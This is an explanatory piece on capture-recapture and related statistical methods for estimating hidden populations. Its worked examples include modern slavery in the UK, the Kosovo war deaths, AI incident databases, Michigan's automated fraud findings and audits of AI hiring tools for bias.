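Most hidden populations have no random sample to serve as a second list, and researchers cannot tell from two ordinary lists alone whether they are dependent. A third list can help. In the example where the police refer victims to the charity and the overlap is 60, suppose a hospital also has a list of 100 victims, independent of the other two.

| On the police list | On the charity's list | On the hospital's list | Victims |
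|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 54 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 14 |
| Yes | No | No | 126 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| No | Yes | No | 81 |
| No | No | Yes | 71 |
| No | No | No | Unknown |

The three lists contain 361 different people. The police and charity lists alone still give an estimate of 500, but the police and hospital lists, which share 20 people, give 1,000. So do the charity and hospital lists, which share 15. This disagreement suggests that the police and charity lists are linked.

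To use all the lists at once, statisticians usually fit a log-linear model, which describes the logarithm of each count in the table as a sum of terms:

log(count) = u + aP + bC + cH + dPC + ePH + fCH + gPCH

P, C and H are 1 for people on the police, charity and hospital lists respectively, and 0 for everyone else. The terms a, b and c reflect how many people each list reaches, while d, e and f measure the dependence between each pair of lists. The last term, g, is the three-way interaction, which measures whether the link between two lists differs between people who are on the third list and people who are not. For people on no list, every term except u is zero, so finding u gives the missing count.

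The model has eight unknown terms and only seven known counts, so statisticians normally assume that g is zero. The assumption is easiest to understand through odds ratios. Among people on the hospital's list, being on the police list multiplies the odds of being on the charity's list by (6 × 71) / (14 × 9) = 3.4. If there is no three-way interaction, the odds ratio is the same among people who are not on the hospital's list. Only one value of the missing count makes that true:

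n₀₀₀ = (n₁₁₁ × n₁₀₀ × n₀₁₀ × n₀₀₁) / (n₁₁₀ × n₁₀₁ × n₀₁₁)

n₀₀₀ = (6 × 126 × 81 × 71) / (54 × 14 × 9) = 639

The subscript digits show whether people are on the police, charity and hospital lists, in that order, so n₁₀₁ is the number on the police and hospital lists only. Adding 639 to the 361 known victims gives the correct total of 1,000, despite the link between the police and the charity.

Analysts often leave out some of the pairwise terms as well. Fewer terms give a narrower margin of error, but the estimate will be biased if the lists are linked in a way the model omits.

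A more cautious approach is to estimate a minimum. The statistician Anne Chao derived a lower bound from f₁, the number of people on exactly one list, and f₂, the number on exactly two. With k lists,

missing cases ≥ (k − 1) / 2k × f₁² / f₂

In the example, f₁ is 278 and f₂ is 77, so the bound is 335 missing cases and the total is at least 696. The formula allows some people to be easier to find than others. People who could never be listed do not invalidate the bound, because they can only raise the true number. But the formula assumes that a given person has the same chance of being on each list and that the lists are not linked. If organisations avoid one another's cases, f₂ is too small and the bound can be higher than the true number.

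### An assumption that the data cannot test

The assumption of no three-way interaction gave the right answer in the example because the hospital's list was independent of the others. If the link between the police and charity lists were instead twice as strong among people who are not on the hospital's list as among those who are, 1,278 people would be missing and the total would be 1,639. If it were half as strong, about 320 people would be missing and the total would be about 680. All three versions fit the seven known counts exactly, so the counts give no reason to prefer one of them, and collecting more cases of the same kind would not help.

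*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) shows that this problem affects every version of the method. Analysts always need an identifying assumption, which connects the people on no list to the people on at least one. A model can fit the known cases perfectly and still be wrong about the missing ones. Adding lists does not remove the problem, because the number of people on no list is still unknown. With four lists, the usual assumption concerns ratios of odds ratios, and it is hard to judge whether that assumption is plausible in a real situation.

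The researchers demonstrate this with civilian deaths in the Kosovo war between March and June 1999. Four lists contained 4,400 deaths, three of them based on interviews with refugees and one on exhumations. Under the usual assumption of no highest-order interaction, the estimate was 16,941 deaths, with a 95% interval from 5,304 to 28,579. The researchers preferred to assume that two of the interview lists, from the American Bar Association and Human Rights Watch, were independent of each other. The lists had 1,528 and 685 deaths, with 108 in common, so the two-list formula gives

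1,528 × 685 / 108 = 9,691

with an interval from 8,074 to 11,308. The two organisations had interviewed refugees in similar places and had not tried to include or avoid each other's witnesses. Even so, Human Rights Watch had chosen where to work partly from reports of abuses, which might have made the same deaths more likely to reach both lists. The researchers therefore tried several strengths of dependence. If the odds of being on the Bar Association's list were 30% lower for deaths missing from the Human Rights Watch list, the estimate would rise to 12,942.

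Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues recommend choosing the assumption based on what is known about how the organisations found their cases, then showing how the result changes if the assumption is somewhat wrong. If no assumption can be justified for a set of lists, they recommend not publishing an estimate.

### Modern slavery in the UK

In 2013, British authorities knew of 2,744 potential victims of human trafficking. Bernard Silverman, then chief scientific adviser to the Home Office, combined the sources of these cases into five lists and used capture-recapture to estimate how many more victims there were.

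| Source | People on the list | On no other list |
|---|---|---|
| Police and National Crime Agency | 1,169 | 995 |
| Government bodies, mostly Home Office agencies | 807 | 695 |
| Non-governmental organisations, such as charities | 567 | 463 |
| The general public | 336 | 316 |
| Local authorities | 94 | 54 |

Only 221 people, about 8%, were on more than one list. The lists were also far from independent. The local authority and charity lists had 18 people in common, so the two-list formula would give a total of about 3,000, barely more than the number already known. The charity and general public lists had one person in common, which would give a total of about 190,000.

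Silverman fitted a log-linear model with terms for each of the five lists and for six of the ten possible pairs, but no three-way interactions. Silverman chose the pairs stepwise, repeatedly adding whichever term most improved the model. In the fitted model, being known to a local authority multiplied the odds of being known to a charity by about 4.6, perhaps because local authorities and charities refer victims to each other. Cases reported by the general public overlapped with other lists less than expected. Silverman suggested that these reports often lacked detail, so part of the apparent dependence may have come from failures to match records.

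The model's estimate was 11,313 potential victims (95% interval 9,918 to 13,046). The Home Office published this as 10,000 to 13,000, which meant that the authorities knew of roughly 20% to 30% of potential victims. The estimate became part of the government's strategy leading up to the Modern Slavery Act 2015. Silverman had called the findings tentative and warned that unmatched records might make the figure slightly too high. Excluding the list of cases reported by the general public changed the result only slightly.

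Chao's formula does not work well on these data. It gives a minimum of about 14,600 potential victims, which is above the top of Silverman's interval. The lists differ greatly in size, and several pairs overlap less than chance would predict, so the formula's assumptions do not hold.

### The dispute over the estimate

In *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019) argued that multiple systems estimation, another name for capture-recapture with several lists, was unsuitable for counting victims of modern slavery. They objected that Silverman had used the data to choose the model and then calculated the interval as if the model had been certain from the start. When they included all ten pairs, the estimate was almost the same, at 11,233, but the interval widened to between 6,155 and 20,761. They also tested the stepwise procedure on simulated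 data with a known total. In the worst case, its 95% intervals contained that total only 39.1% of the time.

They also objected to leaving out three-way interactions, which would occur if, for instance, local authorities referred victims to the police more often when a charity was involved. A model with two three-way interaction terms estimated 5,552 potential victims, with an interval from 4,407 to 7,485, entirely below Silverman's interval. This model scored better on one common measure of how well a model balances accuracy and simplicity, but Silverman's scored better on another. Whitehead and colleagues pointed to a similar conflict in the Netherlands, where two studies had estimated the number of victims in 2014 at 17,812 and 7,840, with intervals that did not overlap.

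Vincent, Bales and colleagues (2020) defended the method in *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation*. Their arguments appear in the critics' reply, *Whitehead et al. Response to “Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation”* (Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues, 2020). Vincent and colleagues said that richer countries previously had no reliable way to estimate the number of victims. They thought that the critics should have run their simulations without the four pairwise terms that Silverman had left out, and that the critics' reasoning would discredit statistical modelling in general. Whitehead and colleagues replied that the procedure ought to work whichever terms are truly present, and that estimating a population is an unusual problem because most of its members are missing from the data.

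Silverman later accepted part of the criticism. In *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery*, Silverman (2019) found that a small proportion of the possible models gave rather different estimates, and that other ways of choosing a model might select one of them. Silverman and two colleagues then developed a method that repeats the whole analysis, including the choice of model, on many resampled datasets. This widened the interval to 9,300–14,300. Intervals of this type contained the true total about 90% of the time in one simulation; in a different simulation, unadjusted intervals contained it 61.4% of the time. Silverman (2020) reported that, by October 2020, the stepwise procedure could also select interactions among three or more lists.

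Resampling largely answers the objection about choosing a model, but it cannot show which interactions affect people who appear on no list. In March 2020, the Office for National Statistics recommended against repeating the method for the UK, partly because the data sources had changed and the statistical model had problems. But it said that the 2014 estimate had used the best data and method available at the time. Rights Lab's *Modern slavery prevalence estimation in the UK*, a later review for the country's Anti-Slavery Commissioner, assesses the method alongside surveys and newer techniques such as automated text analysis.

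### Testing the method on known totals

Nobody knows the true number of victims, so Binette and Steorts tested the method on the same kind of data, using lists whose length they knew. For example, one list had 94 people known to local authorities, 40 of whom were also on other lists. The researchers used the overlaps among those other lists to estimate the size of the whole group, then compared the result with 94. They did this with 11 lists from the UK, the Netherlands and Australia, and left one Dutch list with no overlaps out of the average errors.

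| Method | Typical estimate compared with the true total | 95% intervals containing the true total |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise choice of pairs, with resampling | 16% too low | 90% |
| All lists treated as independent | 25% too low | 88% |
| Average over many models of dependence | 29% too low | 80% |
| Hidden groups with different chances of being listed | 41% too low | 60% |

Binette and Steorts call these results highly encouraging, and the estimates do usually seem to be of the right order of magnitude. The simple method, which assumes independence, did about as well as the more complicated ones. But the groups in the test were small, with few overlaps. Everyone in them was also on at least one list, so the test cannot show how well capture-recapture counts people who avoid every organisation.

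Those people matter because differences in people's chances of being listed can cause large errors. In one of the researchers' calculations, three-quarters of the population is on no list and those chances differ moderately. The estimate is about half the true number, and using six lists instead of three makes almost no difference. With two lists, the estimate is always too low if the differences affect both lists in the same way, but with three or more the error can go in either direction.

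The UK estimate was also sensitive to small changes. With the stepwise method, a threshold of 0.02 for adding a pair gave an interval of 10,000 to 15,000 victims, while a very slightly stricter one gave 10,000 to 30,000. Adding or removing a few cases had a similar effect, so the researchers concluded that the narrow interval was probably a fluke. They recommend publishing results for a range of reasonable settings.

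None of these intervals accounts for people who had no chance of being listed. Silverman pointed out that some victims are still under someone's control and others leave the country without drawing attention to themselves. A domestic worker who never left her employer's house in 2013 may have had no chance of appearing on any of the five lists. If there were 5,000 more people in her position, the counts in the data would not change, so the model would still estimate 11,313.

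## Applying capture-recapture to AI incident records

The estimate of modern slavery in the UK came from existing lists of cases. AI incidents are also listed in several databases, which cover the same kinds of event. If researchers knew how many entries these databases shared, they could estimate the total number of cases without running a survey. But capture-recapture works best with lists compiled in different ways, and most entries in the incident databases come from the news.

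### Where the databases get their cases

The OECD monitor starts with Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor takes about 1,000 AI-related events a day from this service, and its language models keep between 10 and 30. Another model then compares each new summary with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor to check whether they describe the same event.

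The AI Incident Database relies on people to find incidents. Its *Initial Collection Methodology* describes how a research assistant built the first collection from links that two other researchers had gathered, then ran Google searches and read the relevant results on the first three pages. According to that page, readers should treat the entries as "public incidents", meaning those well known enough for the popular or research press to cover. Contributors have since sent in mostly news articles, along with some academic papers, legal filings and social media posts.

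Mengesha and colleagues think the two databases probably draw on largely the same sources, although only one uses an automated process. This list dependence would make the estimated total too small.

The dependence also changes over time. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports into 14 themes and finds that some receive a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and others only occasional attention. The AI Incident Database acknowledges in a 2026 roundup that deepfake scams are common among its new entries because they are prominent in the news. When journalists take an interest in one type of harm, cases of that type become more likely to enter both databases.

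A third database would not solve the problem if it also depended on the news. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, collected 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and AIAAIC, and represented each with a media article. Kumar and colleagues note that the MIT AI Incident Tracker adds labels to the AI Incident Database's records, which makes it even less useful as an extra list. Every case in the tracker would match a case in the database, so the two-list formula would estimate zero missing cases.

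Company disclosures would be a more independent source, but they contain very few incidents. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the reports that companies must file for investors in the United States. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

### Chatbots and self-harm in two databases

Mengesha and colleagues searched both the OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database for cases involving chatbots and self-harm. They then checked how many of the matching entries described individual cases.

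| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries, 2024 | 2 | 8 |
| Individual cases, 2024 | 2 | 1 |
| Matching entries, 2025 | 12 | 77 |
| Individual cases, 2025 | 6 | 3 |

The OECD monitor had far more entries but fewer individual cases. Most of its entries were duplicates or composite stories, such as articles about how chatbots tend to respond badly to people in distress. The other six entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database were three safety tests and three composite stories.

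The comparison does not give how many cases appeared in both databases, so the next table uses hypothetical overlaps. It shows what Chapman's version of the two-list formula would give for 2025, with six cases on one list and three on the other.

| Hypothetical overlap | Different cases on the two lists | Estimated total | Estimated cases on neither list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 27 | 18 |
| 1 | 8 | 13 | 5 |
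| 2 | 7 | About 8 | About 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

With so few cases, one more match can halve the estimate. The usual margins of error don't help much either. For an overlap of one, the 95% interval runs from about 4 to 22, even though the lists already contain eight different cases. For an overlap of three, the standard error is zero, which would wrongly imply certainty that the two databases together had missed nothing.

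Using the raw entries would give larger numbers but a worse estimate. If 5 of the 12 entries in one database matched 5 of the 77 in the other, the formula would give a total of 168, mostly from counting the same stories repeatedly.

Even a precise estimate would cover only newsworthy cases. Suppose chatbots contributed to 100 cases of self-harm in a year and ten of them made the news. If one database independently picked up six of those ten and the other picked up three, the expected overlap would be 1.8 and the estimate would be 6 × 3 / 1.8 = 10. The other 90 cases would not affect the result. The estimate also can't be compared directly with the 4 million failing conversations estimated for 2025, because those are not cases of self-harm.

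An estimate of newsworthy cases could still help the databases' editors. If it suggested that half of the reported cases were on neither list, for example, they might search more local newspapers or search in more languages.

### Finding the real overlap

To measure how much incident databases actually overlap, researchers have to decide which entries describe the same event. Allmendinger and colleagues did this for three databases and counted 9,001 incidents, 2,872 from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC and 6,129 from the OECD monitor. These totals don't show how many incidents were in more than one database, but the matching procedure shows how much the overlap could depend on the matching rules.

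The researchers first merged entries that shared a news article or an AI Incident Database identifier. For most other entries, they looked for ones with similar wording and dates within 45 days of each other, then asked a language model whether they described the same incident. They told the model to keep entries separate in uncertain cases, because "a missed merge leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merge erases an incident."

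That rule is sensible for a catalogue, but in capture-recapture the missed matches would raise the estimate. The 45-day window could have the same effect. Where the researchers knew both the date a harm began and the date a database listed for it, the listed date was typically 117 days later. If one database used the start date and another used the later date, the window would often separate entries about the same case.

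Better matching could even make the estimate less accurate, because it would remove an error that partly offsets the effect of shared news sources.

### A test with a known total

As of December 2026, no published study appears to use capture-recapture to estimate how many people AI has harmed. The closest uses estimate other quantities, such as the number of problems that AI-run security audits miss and the number of errors in labelled data. A study published in November 2026 estimates how many actions by AI agents are missing from incomplete logs. Its estimates could be checked against the true number, unlike those in research on hidden victims.

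Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, replayed recorded sessions in which AI agents had worked through a queue of tasks. Each run contained between 316 and 353 actions. A separate ledger counted all of them, but the estimation method did not use it. Instead, the method had three incomplete records:

| Record | What it contained | Why it was incomplete |
|---|---|---|
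| Sender's log | Requests the agents sent | The connection that delivered it went down |
| Receiver's log | Requests the system received | The connection that delivered it went down |
| End results | The state of the system after the run, and anything sent out | Later actions had undone or overwritten earlier ones |

In the main test, Theodoro shut down both connections together and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later, so the two logs tended to lose the same actions. The end results also missed about 40% of the actions, but for a different reason.

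The method treated the two logs as one list and the end results as the other. In an average run, the logs together contained about 277 actions, the end results contained 200, and 167 were in both. The two-list formula gives

277 × 200 / 167 = 332

which matches the true average. Counting every action that appeared in at least one record would have given only 310.

Theodoro's 95% intervals contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs analysed, or 97%. Before the analysis, Theodoro excluded another 23 runs that had failed checks on whether the test had worked properly, mostly because the computer made some requests late. Counting all 23 as misses would lower the result to 269 out of 300, or 90%.

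Without the end results, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs. The estimates were too low by an average of 54 actions, because the two logs failed together and their large overlap made them look nearly complete. Two databases that rely on the same newspapers would have a similar problem. Adding a record with different gaps helped far more than having two logs of the same kind.

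The method also required that actions missing from both logs be visible in the end results about as often as other actions. Over all the runs, 59.6% of the actions missing from both logs were visible there, compared with 60.4% of the rest. Theodoro simulated what would happen if this condition failed. When actions that could not be seen in the end results were a fifth more likely to be lost from the logs, the interval contained the true value only 19% of the time. The interval was barely wider than before, so an analyst could not have detected the problem from the output.

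This condition would be hard to meet when counting people. Someone too ashamed to call a helpline or go to the police may also be less willing to answer a survey, so all three lists could miss the same victims.

### What inexact matching did

In earlier simulations, Theodoro also tested how accurately records had to be matched. He compared matching by an exact identifier for each action with matching records that described the same effect. The table shows how often the 95% interval contained the true number in two kinds of work.

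| Type of task | Exact identifier | Matching by effect |
|---|---|---|
| Customers and orders | 94.8% | 89.3% |
| Computer infrastructure | 94.6% | 40.1% |

Matching by effect sometimes paired different actions that had done the same thing. These false matches made the logs look dependent on each other, so the method adjusted for a dependence that did not exist. In the later test with real interruptions, matching worked as well without identifiers as with them, apparently because few actions were alike.

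Records about different people can also be alike. Two women of the same age in the same town might each lose $2,000 in the same month to a caller pretending to be a grandson. If a bank recorded one case and a charity recorded the other, descriptions of the event would not be enough to tell whether the records were about one woman or two.

The study is encouraging evidence that the calculation can work, but it used one experimental set-up, and many runs reused the same sessions. Every action also had some chance of being recorded, so the study had no equivalent of people who could never appear on any list.

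### Lists that reach victims by different routes

For AI harms, the equivalent of the end results would be records from organisations that learn about victims without reading about them in the news. Some possible combinations are:

| Harm | Lists that could be combined | A likely source of dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud with a cloned voice | Bank claims, police reports, a survey | A bank may ask customers to report the fraud to the police |
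| Fake sexual images of pupils | Helpline calls, requests to remove images, a school survey | Helpline staff may help callers to request removal |
| Self-harm after chatbot conversations | Hospital records, coroners' findings, court cases | A family may sue because of what a coroner found |

None of these lists is ready to use. A hospital may record an injury without asking about chatbots, and a bank may record a fraudulent payment without knowing what the caller sounded like. Coroners' findings cover only deaths, while most people in hospital records survived, so the two lists would overlap very little even if both were complete. Researchers would need to estimate deaths and injuries separately.

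Some of these records may become easier to obtain. The OECD is developing a way for people to submit incidents directly, and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to its monitor. These additions would be more useful for capture-recapture if each entry listed every source that reported it, because researchers can't calculate the overlap between sources if editors merge them and keep only one label.

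Companies' own records would also help, but they are unlikely to be available soon. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database hoping that companies and governments would contribute to a shared system, but wrote in June 2026 that this had not happened as hoped.

A random survey would be especially valuable as one of the lists, because its selection of people would not depend on publicity or on whether they had asked for help. Suppose that banks in a country of 50 million people have a list of 25,000 customers who lost money to cloned voices. A survey of 10,000 people finds 20 victims, five of whom are on the banks' list. The estimate is

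25,000 × 20 / 5 = 100,000

This is another form of the reporting-rate calculation, since five out of 20 is the share of victims known to the banks. Here, though, researchers get the rate by checking records rather than by asking people to remember whom they told.

The survey alone would also give an estimate of 100,000, with a narrower range of about 56,000 to 144,000. Matching would give a range of about 53,000 to 223,000 because there are only five matches. Matching helps when victims hide the fraud from the interviewer. If half of them did, the survey alone would give 50,000, but matching would still give about 100,000, as long as victims on the banks' list were as likely to hide it as other victims.

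### Agreeing on what counts as a case

Matching two lists requires a shared definition of an incident. Wei and Heim found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, and their own working definition includes near misses. The AI Incident Database also accepts near misses, the OECD monitor separates incidents from hazards, and AIAAIC includes controversies.

Incident counts can depend heavily on how researchers search a database and which records they include. In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) searched the OECD monitor for incidents affecting American workers between January 2023 and August 2024 and found 600 results, 35% of which the monitor had labelled as future threats. The AI Incident Database had no filter for workers, so Ledford searched it by keyword and kept 57 incidents in which AI had already harmed workers or put them at risk.

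Putting 600 and 57 into the two-list formula would be a mistake because the search of the AI Incident Database was not limited to the same period, and Ledford had removed speculative harms from its results. Removing future threats from the OECD list would reduce it from 600 to about 390 and, if the overlap stayed the same, lower the estimated total by 35%.

Incidents are also a poor unit for counting people. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could treat the whole scandal as one incident or each family as a separate one. It is also unclear when the harm began and ended. A court might have a file for each family while a news database has one entry for all of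 them, and no matching rule could turn the two lists into a count of families.

The same problem affects much smaller numbers. The three OECD cases of self-harm in 2025 involved four people, so counting people gives a different total from counting cases. A workable unit for capture-recapture might be one person who suffered a specified harm in a specified country and year, however many times it happened. Each organisation would then need to record enough detail to identify those units.

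Attribution is harder to standardise. Suppose there are 1,000 victims of AI-enabled fraud, with 200 on a bank's list, 150 on a charity's list and 30 on both. If each organisation recognises AI in a random half of its cases, the lists shrink to 100 and 75, and the expected overlap falls to 7.5. The formula still gives 1,000. But if both organisations recognise AI only in the same 500 obvious cases, the lists will be about as short but share about 15 cases, and the estimate will be 500.

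The second situation seems more realistic, because a clumsy fake is easier for everyone to recognise. Researchers could reduce the problem by first matching all fraud cases, whether or not anyone suspected AI. They could then apply the same test for AI involvement to the evidence in every case, although this would still miss fakes that left no evidence.

### Matching people without sharing names

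A helpline can't freely share its callers' names with a bank, but capture-recapture doesn't require names. It uses only the number of people on each combination of lists, which means seven counts for three lists.

To count the people who appear in more than one organisation's records, each organisation can use the same secret key to turn details such as a person's name and date of birth into a code. The organisations send the codes to a separate body that does not have the key. That body counts the matches, publishes the totals and deletes the codes. Very small totals would need extra protection, because a count of one victim in a village could reveal who she is.

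A simple code changes completely if one letter of a name is different, so an error in either record can hide a true match. In the example with lists of 200 and 150 people, suppose that one record in ten on each list contains an error. Only 81% of the 30 true matches, or about 24, would be found, and the estimate would rise from 1,000 to more than 1,200.

Using less detail creates the opposite problem. If the code contained only a person's age, sex and town, spelling would matter less, but different people would share codes. There are 30,000 ways to pair someone on one list with someone on the other, so if one pair in 3,000 matched by accident, there would be about ten false matches and the estimate would fall to 750.

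Researchers could measure both errors by asking some people for permission to check their records by hand. If the codes found 81% of the true matches in that group, they could use that rate to correct the overlap count for everyone else. For fraud, a payment reference number that appears in both bank and police records might avoid much of the problem, as the exact identifiers did for the agents' actions.

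Anonymous callers can inflate the estimate because they can't be matched to the other list. Suppose half of the 150 people on the charity's list gave no name, so only 15 of the 30 matches can be found. Keeping all 150 would double the estimate to 2,000. Using only the 75 who gave their names would return it to 1,000, provided they were as likely as the anonymous callers to be on the other list. But people who refuse to give a name may also be avoiding the bank or the police, which would make the estimate based on named callers too low.

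Asking more callers for their details would make matching records easier, but it could drive some callers away. A teenager who would call a helpline that doesn't ask who she is may not call if it asks for her name and date of birth.

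## Harms that the victim cannot recognise

Helplines, banks and survey researchers only learn about a harm if the victim notices it. If a screening system wrongly rejects a job applicant, she gets the same short email as the applicants it rightly rejects. She doesn't know she has a reason to complain, and if a survey interviewer asks whether AI has harmed her, she will sincerely say no. Few people have heard that AI assesses applications for loans or welfare benefits.

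Some harms are impossible to identify from a single case, even with the whole file. Suppose a system shortlists 10% of men and 8% of equally qualified women. Out of every 1,000 women, about 20 miss a place because of their sex. The system rejects 920 women in total, and nothing in their files separates those 20 from the 900 who would have been rejected even if they were men.

When victims cannot recognise a harm, researchers have to look for it by examining the system. They can check its decisions, give it test cases, or compare outcomes with and without it.

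### Checking a random sample of decisions

An organisation that automates decisions usually keeps a record of them, and that record can serve as a sampling frame. Reviewers draw some decisions at random, judge each one afresh and scale up the share that were wrong:

wrong decisions = total decisions × wrong decisions in the sample / sample size

Suppose a benefits agency's system refused 200,000 applications last year. Reviewers examine 400 of these refusals and find that 12 were wrong, or 3%. The estimate is

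200,000 × 12 / 400 = 6,000

The standard formula gives a 95% interval of 2,700 to 9,300, but for small percentages statisticians often prefer the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.03, n = 400 and z = 1.96, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 1.7% to 5.2%, or about 3,400 to 10,300 wrongful refusals. The range is wide, but the estimate doesn't depend on anyone noticing a harm, blaming a computer or filing a complaint.

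Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly mark 1% of the correct refusals as errors, about four of the 12 cases are false alarms and the estimate should be about 4,000. Having two people judge each file separately, without seeing the system's score, would show how often reviewers disagree. Both could still miss an error that left no trace in the file. For example, a refusal may look correct if the agency lost a document.

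### Michigan's false fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency had to review a huge number of its automated decisions. Its computer system, MiDAS, had helped produce fraud findings against tens of thousands of people, who faced penalties, wage deductions and lost tax refunds (WKAR, 2017). MiDAS was not AI in the modern sense, but researchers could review an AI system's decisions in the same way.

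Unlike the job applicant, the people accused could at least find out about the accusation, but few cases were appealed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers findings made between October 2013 and August 2015. Appeals had resolved 4,955 cases, and another 62,784 had not been appealed. Checking only the appeals for errors would have covered about 7% of the cases.

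The agency reviewed all the unappealed ones.

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases | Share reversed | Cases reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | About 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | About 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | About 44,100 |

Human involvement went along with a much lower error rate, but the investigators still left thousands of false findings in place.

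In December 2016, partway through the review, FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) reported that the agency had checked 22,427 cases and overturned 93% of them. Applying that rate to all 62,784 cases would have given about 58,400 false findings, a third more than the final total, because the first batch was not typical of the rest. A random sample of 400 cases would probably have come within about 3,000 of that total.

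The agency had to open each file to find out whom to repay, though, so a sample would not have been enough. The agency began refunding more than $20.8 million, and the state dropped criminal charges against 186 people. In the example of the 200,000 refusals, the reviewers could help the 12 people they found but would not know who the other 5,988 or so were.

The Michigan review also shows why reviewers should define a wrong decision before they start. In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), published three months before the review ended, reported that the agency owed a refund in 13% of reversed cases. In many of the others, it had never collected the penalty. There were about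 44,000 cases if the harm is a false finding of fraud, but about 5,700 if the harm is losing money and the 13% held until the end.

Some errors may have survived the review because the agency was checking its own files. Over a separate 12-month period, judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency decisions they heard. The agency noted that appeal hearings often bring out facts it had not received.

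A review of decisions cannot find people who never applied or who gave up halfway, because they have no decision file. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021) reports that the share of the state's jobless residents who qualified for benefits fell from 40% to 27% in the years after MiDAS was introduced. Steve Gray, who ran the agency at the time, said the low rate was "baked into the system". But the state had tightened its eligibility laws two years before MiDAS began, so the fall does not show how many people the software itself kept out.

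### Matched test applications

A review of individual decisions can also miss discrimination, because each refusal may look defensible on its own. Researchers detect it by submitting pairs of invented applications that differ only in a detail such as the applicant's name, and comparing the results.

Economists have long tested employers this way. In a 2004 American study, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with CVs that had distinctively White- or Black-sounding names. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) uses a later analysis of 169 such experiments as a benchmark for AI. In those experiments, Black applicants received positive responses at 68% of the rate for comparable White applicants, and disabled applicants at 59% of the rate for applicants without a disability.

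AI hiring tools are easier to test than employers, because a model can score millions of applications without wasting a recruiter's time. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) gave three language models sets of 80 equally qualified candidates whose names suggested different races and genders. The models scored them against job descriptions in 39,814 combinations, producing about 9 million data points, according to *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026). Wilson and Caliskan found that the models significantly favoured White-associated names in 85.1% of their tests and female-associated names in 11.1%.

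These percentages measure how consistently the models favoured a group. They don't show how many applicants would lose out, because a model could favour White names in every test by a large or small margin. The useful result for estimating harm is the gap between the groups' shortlisting rates.

Measuring a small gap in shortlisting rates takes many pairs of candidates. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) describes an audit with 24,024 Black–White pairs, four for each of 6,006 real job postings. The researchers chose schools and past employers to suit each job's location and industry. If the pairs were independent and the tool shortlisted about 10% of candidates, the margin of error on the gap would be about half a percentage point.

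To turn a gap into a number of harms, researchers also need the volume of decisions:

lost shortlistings = applications from the disadvantaged group × gap in shortlisting rates

If the gap in shortlisting rates is two percentage points, Black candidates lose 2,000 shortlistings in a year when the tool scores 100,000 of their applications, and 200,000 when it scores 10 million. The audit measures only the gap. Estimating the total also requires the number of applications, which employers and software companies rarely publish.

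One person can lose several shortlistings, so the number of people affected may be smaller than the number of shortlistings lost. Suppose the 100,000 applications came from 2,000 people who each applied for 50 jobs. If the 2,000 lost shortlistings fell at random, about 64% of these people, or 1,270, would lose at least one. If one shortlisted candidate in five gets the job, the lost shortlistings would mean about 400 lost job offers.

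The gap may also understate how often a name matters. Suppose that 5% of candidates would lose a place if their White-sounding name were changed to a Black-sounding one, while another 3% would gain a place. The gap would be two percentage points, although the tool would treat 5% of candidates worse because of their names. Researchers can't easily see this with human recruiters, who might notice if the same CV arrived twice, but they can have a model score an identical CV under both names.

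An employer could do the same with its real applications to identify some of the individuals affected. It would have to score each version several times, because many models give different answers to the same input. Changing the name would leave other clues to race, such as a college or neighbourhood.

Outside researchers usually test a model with their own instructions and invented candidates. Employers might use a different model, hide candidates' names from it or have staff check the results, so the gap in actual hiring could be larger or smaller than in the tests.

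The harm caused by introducing AI also depends on what it replaced. Suppose an employer's recruiters shortlisted Black applicants at 68% of the rate for White applicants, and a new tool raises that to 80%. The tool still discriminates, but fewer Black applicants lose out than before. The number of people the tool treats unequally therefore differs from the number it leaves worse off than the old process did, and anyone reporting on the tool should specify which number they are estimating.

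### Comparing places with and without a system

If an automated system shuts people out of a benefit, fewer people will receive it wherever the system operates, even if some of those shut out gave up before the system made a decision. Researchers can therefore estimate the effect from enrolment totals, but they need a comparison group to separate it from other causes. The fall in Michigan, for example, could have come from the new laws, the new computer system or both.

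The usual solution is a difference-in-differences estimate:

effect = change in places with the system − change in places without it

Suppose a state automates benefit applications in some of its counties.

| | Recipients before | Recipients a year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counties with the system | 100,000 | 88,000 | −12% |
| Counties without it | 50,000 | 51,500 | +3% |

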